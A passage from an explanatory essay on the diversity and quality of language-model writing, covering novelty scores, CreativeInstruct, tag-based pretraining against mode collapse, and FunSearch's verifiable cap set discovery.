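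$$s = \lambda_v \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda_o \log p(y \mid x)$$

The score's first term is high when the text makes it easy to guess the request, and the second is high when the model was unlikely to write the text. A text can do well on both. For example, a model is unlikely to write a letter in favour of a broken clock, but anyone who reads one can tell that the request was for a letter about the clock. In Cropley's formula, by contrast, a text's effectiveness is its probability, so any gain in novelty lowers effectiveness. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that training with their score improved both the quality and the variety of poems and solutions to mathematics problems. However, the score does not measure whether a letter is true or persuasive, and a letter that repeated the request and then turned to nonsense might also score well.

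### Recovering variety from the base model

Another approach is to teach an assistant when to write like a base model, since base models write more varied text. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) first had a base model and its assistant version write together. The base model chose the next token where many continuations were plausible, while the assistant handled punctuation and chose tokens where one continuation was nearly certain. The researchers collected 12,000 responses to 4,000 writing prompts this way and put special markers around the stretches that came from the base model. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the marked text, so it learned to insert the markers itself and change its style between them.

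They tested five models on stories. GPT-5 mini graded coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The grader that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had trained on professional writers' edits scored the writing from 1 to 10.

| Model | Distance between stories | Coherence | Relevance | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 → 0.458 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 → 0.395 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
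| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 → 0.295 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 → 0.369 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 → 0.301 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Whether the method passes the test depends on which grader is used. Four of the five models wrote more varied stories, and four wrote better ones according to the grader trained on edits. But coherence and relevance fell for all five. The stories may have had fewer clichés but followed the prompt less closely.

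Three annotators also compared the Llama assistant with its retrained version on 50 prompts and found the retrained version more creative in 70.3 percent of comparisons. They saw five stories from each version side by side, so they may have been rewarding variety within a set as well as originality in single stories. The researchers also asked about quality but dropped that question after the annotators agreed with each other less often than chance would predict, so the comparison doesn't show whether retraining preserved quality.

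Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, provide a cleaner test. They divide writing into a choice of what to write about and a choice of how to write it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ is a short list of tags for details such as the topic, setting and people involved. $R$ is the probability of choosing those tags for request $x$, and $Q$ is the probability of the text $y$ given the request and the tags. Developers fine-tune a model to improve $Q$, so that the model follows instructions and writes clearly. If the example responses cover few subjects, fine-tuning also concentrates $R$ on fewer lists of tags.

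To protect $R$, Springer and colleagues train the base model before fine-tuning on documents in which each passage follows tags written by another model. The example responses used in fine-tuning also have tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so the way it chooses tags changes little. When someone makes a request, the model writes the tags first and then a response to match.

On stories beginning "Once upon a time", the largest ordinary base model scored 8.56 for variety of content. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score to 6.88, while the method with tags left it at 8.30, avoiding about 85 percent of the loss. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same, at 62.3 percent with tags and 62.4 percent without. The stories written with tags were also more varied than the ordinary model's at the same judged quality. A model can therefore learn to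 follow instructions and keep most of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning removes.

Adding tags only during fine-tuning restored much less variety, so a developer would have to train a new base model from scratch to get the full benefit. The researchers' largest model had only 2.5 billion parameters, and one of its sample stories includes the line "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable". Tags learned from existing documents also can't include details that only the writer has seen, such as the number of conversations under the clock.

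### Imitating people

A developer can also aim for the variety of human writing directly. Skobelev and colleagues, who brought models' survey answers close to the human level of variety by fine-tuning, also prove a limit on how far the two can differ. They measure repetition by the chance that two independent answers to one request are the same:

$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Three openings with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a chance of 38 percent. If preference training sharpens the probabilities to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, the chance rises to 64 percent. When $p$ describes people's answers and $q$ a model's,

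$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A model that had learned exactly how people answer would produce the same texts at the same rates, so it would write as well as they do and repeat itself as often. If the match is only approximate, the model's probability of repeating itself can differ from people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. This limit guarantees little for essays because the divergence adds up from token to token. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token response has a total divergence of 2. The limit is then about 1.41, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

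Fine-tuning on a single author has a much narrower aim. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's blind comparison, expert judges preferred the machine passages more often than the human ones only after this training. The passages moved away from the usual assistant style and the experts judged them better, which suggests that machine prose doesn't have to be typical to be good.

Those passages were probably more original than ordinary chatbot fiction, but the training aimed to make them as similar as possible to the author's own books. If many people used the same author's model, they might also produce similar stories. School pupils also have no body of work on which to train a model of their own.

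Less typical prose is not always better. In Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026), a reviewer tested a writing model from a new lab that blames the sameness of AI prose on training. The reviewer concluded in August that the model had made the writing "less predictable", but "not necessarily any better". This is one reader's opinion of one model, but it is consistent with the mixed quality scores for MoDA and CreativeInstruct.

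### Claims that a computer can check

All of these methods rely on people or models to judge quality. In mathematics and some other fields, a computer can check a result without relying on anyone's opinion of the wording, and models have produced claims in these fields that are both correct and new.

An early example comes from the cap set problem, which is easiest to describe with the card game Set. Each card has several features, such as colour and shape, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set. With four features there are 81 cards, and the largest such collection has 20. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and until 2023 the largest known collection had 496.

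*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a collection of 512 cards. People wrote a short program that builds a collection card by card, and a language model repeatedly rewrote the part that chooses the next card to try. The software ran each version, scored the collection it built, and gave the better versions back to the model to improve.

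The claim that a collection of 512 cards can contain no set was new even to specialists, and it is easy to check. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them, so a computer only has to go through 130,816 pairs to confirm that the collection contains no set. Language models therefore don't always have to lose quality to gain originality, at least where quality means correctness.

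The check matters because unusual ideas usually fail. Suppose a model makes 5,000 attempts at a problem, and one in 1,000 is right. A perfect checker will find the five correct attempts. Now suppose the attempts are essays, and the judge accepts 95 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. It will accept about five good essays and 250 bad ones, so an accepted essay has only about a 2 percent chance of being good. With such a judge, it is safer to have the model write essays that are usually acceptable, and those are likely to be conventional.

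Checking also changes what a model learns. A reward for correct proofs contains no typicality bias, because sounding familiar doesn't make a proof correct. Variety also helps improve quality. If every attempt is a version of the same solution, the model learns little from having them checked, and according to *PRISM* (2026), improvement stalls. Sahu and colleagues observed this effect when they gave two versions of Qwen3 8B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. On competition problems from outside the training set, the ordinary assistant's accuracy rose only from 43.2 to 43.8 percent, while the version trained for variety rose from 42.8 to 47.8 percent. On problems like those in the training set, though, both gained 3.5 points.

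Varied practice questions also helped other models learn. In *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote mathematics questions for training smaller models. The smaller models averaged 36.1 percent on three tests when trained on questions from the basic version of Verbalized Sampling, 34.3 percent with questions from plain lists and 30.6 percent with questions from direct requests.

A proof checker tests whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving, and most true statements about numbers interest no one. Mathematicians already considered the cap set problem important, so a larger cap set was certain to matter. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, can also be almost unreadable and still pass. Success in such fields therefore doesn't show whether models can put new ideas into good prose.

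The pupil's letter has no such checker, but parts of it can be tested. The school could repair the clock for a month, stop it for the next, and count how often new pupils talk to others in the hall. Testing that one claim would take two months, while a computer can reject thousands of faulty proofs in the same time. The head teacher would still have to decide whether a few more conversations are worth leaving the clock broken.
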